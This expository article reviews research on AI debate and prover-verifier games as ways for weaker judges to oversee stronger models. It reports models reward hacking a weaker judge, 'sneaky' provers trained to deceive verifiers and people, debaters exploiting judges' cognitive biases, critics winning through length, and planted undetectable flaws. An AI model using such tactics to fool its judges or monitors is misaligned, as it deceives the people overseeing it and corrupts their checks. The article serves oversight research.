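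Unlike the verifier in a theorem, a human judge makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 50% and 10%, a false claim passes each round at most 60% of the time. At that rate, it passes 20 independent rounds about once in 27,000 attempts, compared with once in a million if the person made no mistakes. Mistakes can also make true claims fail. If every mistake did so, a true claim would pass all 20 rounds only 12% of the time. These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstands a check will probably get it wrong every time.

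### What happened when people judged

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. The earliest tests of debates about written passages, in 2022, found no significant benefit. Results improved when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). But debaters with a hidden text can help just by quoting it, without making a difficult argument any easier to judge. When Kenton and others removed this advantage in 2024, judges didn't consistently do better with a debate than when they answered on their own.

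More recent studies have measured what judges believed before and after. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about COVID-19 claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known facts about science and technology. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements:

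| Judge and topic | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
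| Gemma-3-4B, science and technology | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate beat consultancy for people in both studies. The 16-point gain in the second study is less impressive than it looks, because people who start below 50% will move towards 50% even if a debate only confuses them. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives the final figure a margin of about plus or minus 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than chance. Confusion can't explain the improvement on COVID-19 claims, since those judges started above 50%.

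Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining the verdicts of several people and giving more weight to confident ones. Discussing a debate in a group added nothing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B ended up close to guessing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps only some AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another could criticise the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, criticism improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting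 wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the judge's score. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test both conditions before relying on a critic.

### Persuasion without evidence

A debater can also win by exploiting a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two models argue over who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. Across 369 judges, the changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped a side whether or not it was right.

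None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics is probably smaller than the one measured. However, training that rewards winning would select for effective tactics in much the same way. The experiment manipulated only one side at a time, so it can't show whether the effects would cancel out if both sides used these tactics.

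*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people began with little confidence in their answer. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People were talking with a model, not judging a debate, so no opponent pointed out the model's errors. The results still suggest that a judge who knows little about a subject can't rely on false arguments sounding weaker.

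AI judges have their own biases. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), changing the order of two answers reversed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from stronger models. Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In juries made up of copies of one small model, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94, where 1 would mean the copies always erred together.

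### Training models to be easier to check

Debate can also be part of training, where a model has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If a share r of the judge's votes went to the solver, the rewards were:

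solver: r

critic: 1 − r

The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of this training, so they could see when the model was fooling the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, an example of Goodhart's law. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra percentage points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

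This worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. They repeatedly trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that fool it. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

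But the same people became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. Training it to satisfy a small verifier evidently also made it better at deceiving people. Training the verifier also requires known answers, so the method can't by itself show that solutions to new kinds of problems will be trustworthy.

Making solutions easier to check can also make them less accurate, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, but nobody has yet measured how much the rewriting helps people.

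### Mistakes that are hard to find

The debate about a million numbers works because the honest debater can always say which half is false. Suppose instead that a model presents an argument with 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. A judge who examines 100 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge also can't rely on the opponent's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

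Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Freivalds' test avoids the problem because a single wrong entry affects the result for at least half of the possible coin tosses, whereas a mistake in an ordinary argument may be visible only in the step where it occurs. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate aims to reduce the problem, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test it. In their programming problems, a critic could often point to a specific input that made the solution fail.

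Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of certain kinds of model can plant flaws that no feasible test will detect. Checking each answer still protects against such flaws. A planted flaw could make a model give the wrong greatest common divisor for a particular pair of numbers, but the checking program would reject any proof the model gave for that answer.
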